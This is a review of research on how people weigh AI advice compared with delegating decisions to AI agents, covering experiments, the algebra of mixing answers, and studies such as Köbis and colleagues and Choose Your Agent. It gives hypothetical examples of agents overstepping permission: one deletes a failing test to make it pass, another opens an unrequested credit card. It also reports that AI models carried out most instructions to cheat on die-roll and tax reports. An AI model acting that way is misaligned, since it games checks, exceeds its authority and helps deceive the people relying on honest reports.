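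Two features of the experiment make the recovery harder to interpret. Leffrang and colleagues ignored the direction of each move when they calculated the weight, so a participant who moved away from the advice got the same positive score as one who moved equally far towards it. Participants also saw the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they may have known that the first mistake was unusual. Someone whose first answer from a new AI system is bad often has no such record.

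Gill and colleagues studied reliance over many more rounds in Rock–Paper–Scissors. Perfectly random play is impossible to beat, but people tend to fall into patterns, such as repeating a choice that has just won. The researchers trained an algorithm to exploit these patterns. In each round with advice, players made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and either kept their choice or switched. They then saw the result and what it would have been if they had chosen the other option.

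Players often used the algorithm too little, particularly after early errors, but relied on it increasingly after early successes. Early results deserve little weight in this game because an algorithm that wins 40 per cent of rounds (random play wins a third) will still win none of the first three about one time in five (0.6³ = 0.216).

Players who rejected the advice were consistently more likely to reject it again, while the reactions of those who accepted it depended on the outcome. A lack of information doesn't explain this pattern, because players could see what the rejected recommendation would have brought. Players who were more familiar with algorithms relied on the advice more and also responded differently to outcomes.

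Studies of people's actual decisions are also inconclusive. Gill and colleagues cite two such studies. In Liu and colleagues (2022), store managers kept their initial attitudes to an algorithm even after good results. In Lin, Kim and Tong (2022), diabetes patients relied more on an algorithm after they made mistakes themselves, but not after the algorithm made mistakes.

### What judges see on each trial

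When judges in these experiments receive advice, they can compare it with the answer they already gave to the same question. Some experiments also tell judges how the advisor performed in the past, or reveal the correct answer or result after they decide. Users of an AI agent that acts may have neither an answer of their own nor one from the agent to compare.

| Task | Source | Own answer | Advisor's answer | Past performance | Correct answer or result |
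|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances, constant or changing advisors | Schultze and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weights of objects | Schultze and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Rank among 61 | No |
| Distances, best or worst advisor | Schultze and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Rank among 76, for half the students | No |
| Water levels | Leffrang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Average error over 34 periods | Yes |
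| Rock–Paper–Scissors | Gill and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Earlier rounds against the algorithm | Yes, with the result of the other option |

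## Which findings need a person who makes the final choice?

In an experiment on estimating distance or rainfall, the judge writes down an answer before seeing any advice. The advice answers the same question in the same unit, and nothing happens until the judge has read it. The judge can follow it in part, loses nothing by ignoring it, and is responsible for the final figure. These six conditions are easy to overlook because most experiments meet them, but an AI agent that acts can violate all six. Booking a trip and changing a program's code are useful examples because both take many steps and people already give both tasks to agents.

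### Where an agent's task departs from the experiment

Discounting advice means preferring one's own answer to it, so a person can do it only if they have an answer of their own. A traveller usually has one for part of a trip, such as a rough budget or a departure time, but not for whether to change planes in Frankfurt or pay extra for a refundable fare. A programmer who asks an agent to speed up a slow web page may not know which file is causing the delay, and so has no solution of her own to compare with the agent's.

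Having no initial opinion can help people use advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) ran three studies that compared "full-view" participants, who could form an opinion before using other people's estimates, with "blindfolded" participants, who couldn't. The blindfolded participants were more accurate but less confident. The experiments in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* show that people with an initial opinion can also become more overconfident when advice agrees with it.

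But the blindfolded participants had several opinions to combine, whereas someone who delegates usually sees only what one agent did. Forming an answer first therefore helps people check the agent's work more than it helps them produce a better estimate. For example, a traveller who decided beforehand that €200 is a fair price will notice that a €600 ticket is odd.

The agent's result may also not fit on any scale the person was using. In the distance experiments, judge and advisor both give a number of kilometres. A trip, however, has a price, a departure time, refund terms and a hotel. The agent's version might cost €40 less but leave two hours earlier, and no one can measure the difference between the two trips without deciding how much those two hours of sleep are worth. Code is even harder to place on a scale, because two fixes can both work without sharing a line, and combining half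 of each would probably produce code that doesn't run.

An instruction is not an initial estimate either. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) argue that delegation works best when people can state their preferences in advance, a machine can check the outcome, and little is at stake. They rate a nonstop round trip for under $500 as highly delegable and a honeymoon in Japan as barely delegable. The ratings in this position paper are the researchers' own judgments, but the flight example shows that what a traveller typically gives an agent is a limit. A $300 ticket is consistent with that limit, so it makes no sense to enter 500 in the formula as the traveller's initial estimate.

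An agent's actions, unlike advice, change the choices that remain. Once an agent has bought a flight that lands on Thursday evening, the traveller needs a hotel for Thursday night. Code is closer to advice, because programmers keep earlier versions and can usually discard a change after reading it, but they can't undo what the program did while the agent was running it, such as emailing customers. Programmers can also keep some of an agent's changes and reject others. A traveller can't buy part of a ticket, so the compromises that judges in experiments choose most often aren't available.

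A judge who ignores advice loses only the chance of a better answer. Even so, *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites earlier research that found people use advice they have paid for more than free advice of the same quality. Rejecting an agent's work after the fact can cost money. For example, a traveller's agent might buy a €300 ticket with an €80 cancellation fee. If the traveller then finds an equally good flight for €240, cancelling would cost €80 to save €60, so she keeps the first ticket. A researcher who counted this as acceptance would overestimate her trust in the agent.

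### An unauthorised action is not a wrong estimate

An estimate can be off by a little or a lot, and a judge can allow for that by giving the advisor less weight. An agent can also do something nobody permitted. A coding agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test. A booking agent looking for a cheap flight might sign the traveller up for an airline credit card to get a discount.

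The traveller never considered whether to open an account, so there aren't two answers to compare. A weight of 0.4 would also be meaningless, because she can't open 40 per cent of an account. Accuracy is also separate from permission. The agent had no permission to apply for the card, even if the flight is the cheapest available. An agent that books a poor flight within its instructions has made an error without exceeding its permission.

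An average error therefore doesn't show how often an agent oversteps. Two agents could both overpay by 5 per cent on average, while only one of them opens an unwanted account, on one trip in a hundred. Anyone who knew only their price records would rate them the same. The three factors that Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose don't distinguish them either, because their test of an outcome is whether the chosen item meets the user's criteria, and the cheap flight does. People might well avoid the agent that opens accounts if they had a record of its unauthorised actions, but they would be judging its conduct, and the weight of advice wasn't designed to measure that judgment.

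### Who answers for the result

People may take advice to share responsibility for errors as well as to be more accurate. Harvey and Fischer gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then withdrew feedback and offered advice. Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Harvey and Fischer interpret this as sharing responsibility when an error would be serious. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that people try harder to be accurate when accuracy matters.

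Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, set the two motives against each other. They asked managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to plan a year's production of walking aids, using a sales forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI. Every manager got the same deliberately poor forecast, so those who wanted to be accurate and earn a larger bonus should have changed it. Managers who missed actual sales by more than 10 per cent had to justify the error in writing, but some were exempt if they had left the forecast unchanged.

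When the advice came from the human expert, the way out reduced the average adjustment from 5.05 to 2.76 per cent (p = 0.008 in the regression). When it came from the AI, the average adjustment was 5.18 per cent without the way out and 5.99 per cent with it. The managers seem to have used the expert, but not the software, to avoid blame. However, this difference between expert and AI was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.059). The groups were also small, because the researchers excluded 82 of the 225 managers for failing comprehension questions, and only 23 managers had a human expert to blame.

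Aschauer and colleagues also cite Stout and colleagues (2014), who found that people who expected to justify their decisions preferred to let a software agent make travel arrangements. This seems to conflict with what the managers did, but the two tasks differ in who makes the final choice. A manager who leaves an AI's forecast unchanged still submits it, while a traveller who delegates can say the software picked the flight. If this explains the conflicting results, fear of blame gives people a reason to let an AI act but does little to make them follow its advice.

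### Looser instructions, less honesty

How people hand over a task also affects what they ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed 597 Americans ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others used one of three ways to instruct a simple program to report for them. A second study gave 801 people the same task but let those offered the program report for themselves instead, and the results were very similar.

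| Who reported the rolls | What the participant specified | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each report | About 95% |
| A program following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | One of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

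A participant who rolls a two and reports a six has to state the lie, as does one who writes a rule turning twos into sixes. A participant who turns a dial towards profit never specifies a false report. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that such plausible deniability would make cheating morally easier. But honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which they had not predicted, so deniability can't be the whole explanation. They also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the idea that people felt less responsible is still an inference from their behaviour.

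The dial probably exaggerates the contrast. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so about 14 per cent of people who set it at random would have chosen that one. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, and relabelling the ends of the dial made no difference.

Köbis and colleagues also expected more people to delegate when they could give vague instructions. In the second study, about half delegated regardless of the kind of instruction they could give. The chance to avoid an explicit lie changed what people asked for but not how many delegated, which is some evidence against the idea that people delegate to escape blame.

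Today's AI agents take instructions in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a goal. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for an AI model to report die rolls. They classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. There was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, people asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents.

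The agents differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current, so newer ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most.

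Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made them behave better in a game where players must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. People can also behave worse when they delegate to other people rather than machines. The same paper cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who chose someone to share money on their behalf tended to choose whoever would give away the least.

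### What becomes of each finding

Of five well-known findings on advice, only sensitivity to accuracy requires neither an initial estimate nor a final one.

| Finding | What it requires | Under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric discounting | The person's own estimate, and advice on the same scale | Changes form: the person keeps tasks that the agent would do better |
| Distance effect | A measurable gap between the two answers | Undefined, unless the person has an answer to compare with the result |
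| Accuracy sensitivity | Some information about how well the other party performs | Keeps its meaning |
| Confidence effect | Confidence in a particular initial estimate | Changes form: confidence in doing the task oneself |
| Compromise | Possible answers between the two, and freedom to choose one | Undefined for a single action such as a purchase |

In the results that Bailey and colleagues pooled, information about the advisor's quality was the best predictor of how much weight people gave advice. People can use the same information to decide whether to delegate, and they may use it better there than when weighing advice. Harvey et al. (2000), in *Using advice and assessing its quality*, gave people advice from four sources and asked them to make a judgment and to estimate how likely each piece of advice was to be correct. Combining the advice according to people's own estimates gave better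 results than their judgments did. Choosing an agent requires only the assessment, so people who delegate avoid having to combine advice, which participants did badly. They still need as good a basis for their assessment as those participants had.

Findings about confidence are harder to apply to delegation. Wang and Du's *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* studied judges' confidence in their initial decisions. Someone who delegates has made no initial decision and has only confidence in their general ability, which can differ from confidence in a particular decision. A traveller may think she is good at finding cheap flights but have no idea what a flight to Tashkent should cost. She would rely heavily on advice if she were judging that flight, but might still choose herself if asked in advance who should book her trips.

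### Three predictions about delegation

One prediction is that people who discount an AI's advice will delegate to it less than its accuracy warrants. To test this, a researcher would measure each person's weight of advice in an estimation task, then offer the same AI as an agent and count how often the person keeps a task the AI would do better. The prediction fails if heavy discounters keep no more of these tasks than other people.

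*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found that people in general delegate too little. Its 50 participants repeatedly chose between two shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10, and in others it avoided a £10 loss. The outcomes were random, so participants were right half the time. After seeing an algorithm's success rate and fee, they could let it choose instead. The researchers calculated that an algorithm that was right 90 per cent of the time and charged £5 was worth £4, less than the £5 a participant could expect from guessing.

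In an experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, delegating was the better option in half of the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29 per cent of all rounds. They kept about 48 per cent of the choices they should have delegated, and delegated only 5 per cent of those they should have kept. The experiment did not measure the weight of advice, so it can't show whether the participants who discounted advice most also delegated least.

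Accuracy sensitivity suggests a second prediction, that people will delegate more to a good agent if they are told how accurate it is. In the shapes experiment, participants delegated in just over half of the rounds in which the algorithm was worth its fee and in 5 per cent of the others, so they clearly used the accuracy figures. But they had those figures in every round, and a proper test needs a comparison group that isn't given them.

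The prediction also assumes that people want accuracy. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

Finally, if people give one source's advice more weight than another's, they should also hand that source more decisions. In a related study, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between advisors instead of measuring weights. Each of 121 participants read three AI advisors' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. The first advisor recommended what the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same thing for different reasons. The third argued from the participant's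 values but recommended the opposite. When asked whom they would go to for advice, participants chose the third most often, in 40 per cent of cases.

That lead disappeared when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, even tasks on which the advisor would only be consulted. The power to act therefore can't be what removed it, and the fact that the three were about equally popular as agents isn't good evidence against the prediction. The lead may have disappeared because participants hadn't seen how the advisors would handle the new tasks.

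### Comparing oneself with the agent, and giving up control

These predictions might hold because weighing advice and delegating both involve comparing oneself with someone else. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* describes a model of delegation in which people consider the options, judge how well they and the delegate would each decide, and then either decide or delegate. If the same comparison also determines how much weight people give advice, anything that changes the comparison should affect both advice-taking and delegation.

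*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides some support. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and each time either accepted its output or acted on their own. The more accurate they believed the AI was, the more they relied on it. This belief also carried over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy differed. When participants' estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

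Biswas and colleagues call this choice delegation, but accepting or rejecting an output is closer to an approval step than to letting an agent book a trip without review. Their account of self-confidence is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, among participants with the same beliefs about the AI, the more self-confident ones relied on it less, but according to the introduction, self-confidence did not predict reliance once the researchers controlled for those beliefs.

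The case against is that people give up control when they delegate, but not when they take advice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants how often they thought they picked the right shape, and found that overconfidence did not explain their reluctance to delegate. Participants seemed to know that they were giving up money, and the researchers conclude that people value choosing for its own sake. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists the desire for agency among the reasons people avoid algorithms, and gives vacation planning as an example.

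Park and colleagues asked participants whom they would consult and whom they would let act on the same six hypothetical tasks. Participants turned down all three advisors in 12 per cent of cases when asked whom they would consult, but in 38 per cent when asked whom they would let act. Similarly, in the die-roll and tax studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74 per cent of participants said, after both doing the task and delegating it, that they would rather do it themselves in future.

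The model in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* allows for this with a separate preference for or against delegating. This preference can go either way because people who hand over a decision lose control but may also be relieved of responsibility.

If everyone disliked losing control equally, people would delegate less overall, but those who thought better of an agent would still delegate more than those who thought worse of it. The predictions about discounters and preferred advisors could fail only if the value of control varies between people or between agents. Suppose one traveller expects an agent to save her €30 and would pay €10 to choose the flight herself, so she delegates. Another expects it to save him €50 but would pay €60 to choose, so he books his own flight. He thinks better of the agent than she does and would probably give its advice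 more weight, but he doesn't let it act. The prediction about known accuracy is more likely to hold, because a higher success rate makes delegating more attractive to both travellers.

Researchers would have to measure advice-taking and delegation in the same people to find out how common the second traveller is. Few have studied delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that a meta-analysis of over 100 experiments on humans working with AI found only a small number in which people formally handed over the authority to decide.

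## What is lost when a person cannot mix their own answer with the agent's?

Someone who delegates usually can't compromise between their own answer and the agent's. For numerical decisions, simple algebra shows when this makes the result worse and when it helps by keeping people from using advice badly.

### When handing over beats mixing

Bednarik and Schultze calculated the error of a mixed answer when the judge's and the advisor's errors are independent. The calculation below also covers errors the two share. Its numbers are illustrative, not experimental results.

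Let J be the person's mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between their answers and the truth, and let A be the same for the AI. Assume that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let C be the covariance of their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the two tend to miss in the same direction. A person who gives the AI's advice a weight of w ends up with (1 − w) times their own answer plus w times the AI's. The error of that answer is the same mixture of the two errors, so squaring it and taking the average gives:

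error of the mixed answer = (1 − w)²J + w²A + 2w(1 − w)C

Handing over the decision gives an error of A. Handing over is therefore better when A is smaller than the expression above. Subtracting w²A from both sides and dividing by (1 − w) turns this into a threshold:

A < [(1 − w)J + 2wC] ÷ (1 + w)

A person who ignores the AI's answer (w = 0) should hand the task to the AI whenever the AI is more accurate. If the errors are independent, a person who always averages the two answers equally (w = 0.5) should hand it over only when A is less than a third of J. Bednarik and Schultze derive the same ratio as the point at which a judge should stop averaging and adopt the better answer.

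Suppose J is 100, so the person typically misses by about 10 units, and w is 0.3, somewhat below the average in experiments.

| Errors | A | Handing over wins if A is below | Error when mixing at 0.3 | Better option | Best weight | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 53.8 | 54.8 | Mixing | 0.61 | 39.0 |
| Independent | 25 | 53.8 | 51.3 | Handing over | 0.80 | 20.0 |
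| Correlation of 0.5 | 64 | 72.3 | 71.6 | Handing over | 0.71 | 57.1 |

When the errors are independent and A is 64, the AI is clearly more accurate than the person, who gives its advice only half the weight it deserves. Yet delegating would raise the error from 54.8 to 64, because independent errors partly cancel even in a badly weighted mixture. So a person who gives advice too little weight can still do worse by delegating. This person should give the advice more weight. Averaging the two answers would reduce the error to 41, close to the best possible result, and the person wouldn't need to know who is more accurate.

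When A is 25, a person does better than the AI alone only if they give its advice a weight of more than 0.6. Someone who can't be persuaded to give it that much weight should hand the task over to the AI.

The best possible mixture is never worse than handing over, because it can give the AI's answer a weight of 1. If the errors are independent, handing over adds A² ÷ (J + A) to the error of the best mixture. That is 25 units when A is 64, 5 when A is 25, and 0.15 when A is 4. The loss is therefore small when the AI is far more accurate than the person, and it grows as their accuracy becomes more similar.

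### Moving a little every time, or all the way sometimes

These figures assume that the person gives the advice the same weight every time. A judge who declines the advice seven times out of ten and adopts it three times also has an average weight of 0.3, but never combines the answers, so no errors cancel. If A is 64 and the judge can't tell which answers are better, the average error is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 64, or 89.2, compared with 54.8 for a judge who moves 30 per cent of the way each time.

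The same is true of the earlier invented group of 100 judges, of whom 35 declined the advice, 10 adopted it and 55 went halfway. With independent errors and A at 64, their average error would be just under 64, about the same as if they had all delegated. If each judge had given the advice the group's average weight of 0.375, the average error would have been 48. So we can't tell from an average weight alone whether people would gain by delegating.

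If rejecting an AI's proposal means using one's own answer, an approval step forces everyone to choose between the two. When the AI is more accurate than the person, someone who can't tell good proposals from bad ones will do worse than someone who delegates, because each rejection replaces the AI's answer with one that is less accurate on average. Approval improves accuracy only if the person can recognise enough of the bad proposals.

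A yes-or-no decision has no halfway answer, but it can still benefit from combining the person's evidence with the agent's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1 per cent. Suppose treatment is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. If the doctor delegates the decision to an AI that uses only its own evidence, no one is treated. A doctor who sees the AI's result could treat the patients both have flagged.

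### When the person and the AI know the same things

In the table, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to make handing over the better option when A is 64. Amin and colleagues explain such correlations with a model in which the person and the AI draw on a common pool of equally informative clues. They define overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, which is C ÷ J in the notation used here, or 0.4 in the correlated example. The best mixture, at 57.1, still beats the AI alone because the person also has some clues that the AI lacks.

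If the AI has all of the person's clues and more, C equals A and the best weight on its answer is 1, so mixing in the person's answer could only make it worse. For example, an AI with four times as many clues as the person, including all of the person's own, would have an A of 25 and a correlation of 0.5.

Amin and colleagues also examine correlation neglect, in which a person knows how accurate each source is but doesn't notice the overlap between them, and so treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. A doctor who reads a scan and then sees that an AI reached the same conclusion from the same scan might become much more certain than she should.

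When the overlap is below one half, seeing the AI's answer always improves the person's decisions in this model. Above one half, seeing a weak AI's answer makes them worse, because the person counts the same evidence twice and learns little new. At very high overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the two together. The threshold for this depends on what everyone knew beforehand, and is 0.75 if that knowledge is as informative as the person's own evidence.

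Amin and colleagues conclude that if people keep making this mistake, handing over to the AI will eventually become the best option as AI improves. But in their model the AI can use only the clues it has access to, so whether it becomes accurate enough depends on the field and on how much evidence only a person can gather.

Discounting advice can add more error than correlation neglect does. In the correlated example, someone who wrongly believed the errors were independent would give the advice a weight of 0.61 and have an error of 58.1, barely above the best possible 57.1. The person who discounts the advice to a weight of 0.3 has an error of 71.6.

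People can also make both mistakes together. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and didn't account for the overlap between the two. The researchers recommend that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, cases go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

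### Information that only the person has

The formula uses one weight for every case, but a person's knowledge is more useful in some cases than in others. Suppose a shop's algorithm forecasts sales of 100 crates of water every week. In an ordinary week the manager would guess 80, but the algorithm's forecast is right. Next week a street festival, which isn't in the algorithm's data, will add 40 crates. The manager raises her own guess to 120, but the best forecast is 140.

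If she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 each time, she orders 90 crates in the ordinary week, which is 10 too few, and 110 in the festival week, which is 30 too few. She should have followed the algorithm in the ordinary week and overruled it in the festival week. If the algorithm places the orders itself, it orders the right number in the ordinary week and 40 too few in the festival week.

No compromise between 100 and 120 reaches 140. The weight of advice for the perfect answer is (140 − 120) ÷ (100 − 120), or −1. Researchers who set negative weights to 0 would record that the manager had ignored the algorithm, even though she had combined its forecast with her own knowledge perfectly.

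Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, use the term "naive advice weighting" for the habit of giving an algorithm a constant weight. They asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. As they had expected, participants tended to follow the algorithm too closely when they had valuable information of their own and not closely enough when they didn't. This habit increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

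When participants could see which information the algorithm used, their error fell by 25 per cent, even though they still couldn't see how it reached its predictions. In a third experiment, participants were encouraged to depart from the algorithm only to account for information it lacked, and their error fell by 34 per cent. Under that approach, the manager would start from 100 and add 40 for the festival, without making her own forecast.

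*Warnings and Endorsements* applies a similar idea to unusual cases. AI often does well on cases like those in its training data and badly on others, so people should correct it more on the unusual ones. The researchers expected people's corrections to differ too little between the two kinds of case.

A person can also pass on private information before the AI acts. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much to adjust an algorithm's forecast for information that they have and it lacks, instead of asking for their own forecast. Using simplified mathematical models, it proves that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. The manager would enter "plus 40", and an agent could order 140 crates without waiting for approval. This only works if she knows about the festival in time and realises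 that the agent lacks that information.

### Other costs and benefits of mixing

The formula also assumes that the AI gives the same answer whether it advises or acts. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* notes that most algorithms choose their recommendations as if people will follow them exactly, and proposes a method that allows for people following them only in part. Suppose an AI estimates that a traveller should spend €230 on a flight. If she initially plans to spend €200 and moves only 30 per cent of the way towards advice, the AI would have to recommend €300 to get her to €230. If the same system later bought tickets itself and its developers forgot to remove this adjustment, it would spend €70 too much, as would a traveller who followed its advice exactly.

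Finally, mixing takes time, because the person has to work out an answer and then read the AI's. Suppose each unit of squared error costs 10 cents. When the errors are independent and A is 64, mixing at a weight of 0.3 saves 92 cents per decision compared with handing over, and mixing at the best weight saves €2.50. When A is 25, mixing at the best weight saves only 50 cents. If working out an answer takes ten minutes, many people would reasonably hand over even though mixing would be more accurate.

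### Mixing without an approval step

An agent that acts can sometimes carry out a mix of its own answer and a person's. If a shop manager plans to order 200 crates and the agent would order 300, the shop can program the agent to order 230. The manager's answer then has a weight of 0.7, even though she never accepts or rejects anything. The shop could also calculate the weight from the manager's and the agent's past errors, which would avoid the manager's tendency to discount the agent's answer.

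Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a general rule of this kind for organisations:

executed action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently of the AI. The delegation weight, α, runs from 0, where the organisation follows the reference process, to 1, where it follows the AI. If the AI recommends putting 60 per cent of a fund into shares, the reference process recommends 40 per cent and α is 0.3, the fund puts in 46 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the weight of advice, but α measures how much authority the organisation gives the AI, not anyone's opinion of the AI's answer. If the reference process is itself a computer model, nobody needs to make an initial estimate.

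In Dixon's scheme, α can change with every decision. It tends to fall when the organisation is uncertain about current conditions, when its beliefs have shifted abruptly, and when the possible losses are large. The scheme also includes the cost of human review and a penalty for moving far from the reference process. The AI can't gain authority merely by reporting more confidence, whereas people taking advice often follow a confident advisor.

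Dixon tested the scheme on simulated data and historical market data and compared it with five simpler rules. One of these, which quickly moves back towards the reference process, did best when the AI was consistently poor. Dixon's scheme scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. But the score rewarded much the same things that the scheme is designed to maximise, which gave the scheme an advantage over rules designed for other purposes. The tests also can't show whether managers would set the weights sensibly.

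A person can blend two recommendations only if every point between them is a permissible action, which Dixon states explicitly as a mathematical assumption. This is usually true of shares of a fund but not of flights. It can be false even when the actions are numerical. If a supplier's smallest order is a pallet of 500 crates, a shop can't order 150. A vehicle that averages a safe path to the left of a tree with one to the right will hit the tree.

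A person's judgment can sometimes be blended with a machine's even when their actions can't be. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) combines the answers of people and machines according to how confident each is. This consistently improved the team's performance in classifying images and forecasting results in neuroscience. The person still has to make a judgment but doesn't have to decide how much weight the machine's deserves.

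An organisation can also delegate a share of cases. If it hands over a random 30 per cent when A is 64, the average error is 89.2, the same as for the judge who adopts advice three times in ten, because each case still gets only one answer. Handing over only the cases that the AI does well works much better. Suppose the AI's error is 16 on half of the cases and 112 on the other half, while the person's is always 100. Handing over the first half gives an average error of 58, compared with 64 for handing over everything. If the person also sees the AI's answers on the remaining cases and gives them a weight of 0.3, the average falls to 37.5, provided the errors are independent.

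Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion about which cases to hand over, but a different one about the value of advice on the rest. The best policy they found lets the AI decide when it is confident and sends uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. One likely reason is that an uncertain prediction about whether a claim is true gives a fact-checker little information. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated their own information than because they distrusted the AI.

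Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's method requires that a person's chance of classifying a case correctly depend only on how probable each answer is given the AI's prediction. Amin and colleagues object that this usually isn't true when the person and the AI share evidence. Still, the method accurately predicted the results of policies that weren't used to develop it.

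## What happens when the same AI advises in one condition and acts in another?

People might treat an advisor and an agent differently only because one is better at the task. To isolate the effect of the AI acting, researchers have to keep its ability the same and vary only what the person can still do about its answer. A handful of experiments do this or come close. Several of them paid participants for good results, which makes them more informative than Park and colleagues' hypothetical tasks.

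### One model in three roles

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people play a bargaining game in 81 groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but the other colours are worth different amounts to different players, who know only their own values. If a red chip is worth 30 cents to one player and 80 cents to another, they can swap it for a green chip and both gain. Players take turns proposing a swap, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals, and players earn a bonus based on how much they gained.

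Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an Advisor, the model recommended a move, which the player could submit, change or ignore. As a Coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a Delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and nobody could see whether another player's offer came from the AI.

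The researchers measured each group's gain as a share of the largest gain possible in its game. When the model played all three seats in simulations, it gained 59.5 per cent of the maximum, compared with 53.7 per cent for groups of people without AI. The players didn't know that the model was better than they were.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
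| Share of offers for which players used it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Group gain compared with groups without AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Joint gain per trade, offers made with AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Joint gain per trade, offers made without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |
| Completed trades | 324 | 372 | 352 |

The remaining 21 per cent of players said they would rather have no AI. Players preferred the Advisor to the Delegate by more than two to one, yet they used the two almost equally often. They asked the Advisor for help with 55 per cent of their offers and let the Delegate make 49 per cent. When responding to other players' offers, they used the Advisor 29 per cent of the time and the Delegate 26 per cent. The survey question allowed only one answer, so it couldn't show how close the second choice was. From the survey alone, we would expect players to avoid the Delegate far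 more than they did.

Players who trusted AI more before the game used it more in all three roles, with a correlation of about 0.25. Trust therefore predicted both whether people asked AI for advice and whether they let it act, but it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in use.

The Coach condition most resembles a judge-advisor experiment, because players chose a move before they received the model's advice. Only 30.5 per cent changed their offer afterwards. When they responded to other people's offers, they kept their first decision 96 per cent of the time. In the Advisor condition, the model's proposal came first, and players who asked for an offer submitted it unchanged 71 per cent of the time. This difference fits the idea that people discount advice mainly because they already have an answer.

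Neither figure is a weight of advice, and the contrast between them is probably too large. The Coach must have approved of some drafts, which left players nothing to change, and players who wanted to write their own offer could skip the Advisor.

### Does human editing explain the Delegate's advantage?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's better results to a "human filter". With the Advisor or the Coach, people skip the model's help, edit its proposals or ignore its comments. Their own offers tend to be cautious, such as one-for-one chip trades. The Delegate's proposals reach the other players unedited.

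Editing was probably not the main problem, because trades that players proposed with the Advisor's help were worth almost as much on average ($3.20) as trades the Delegate proposed ($3.29). Players edited only 29 per cent of the offers they requested from the Advisor. The edits reduced the size of the trade by about half a chip on average, when a typical trade in these games involved about 12 chips.

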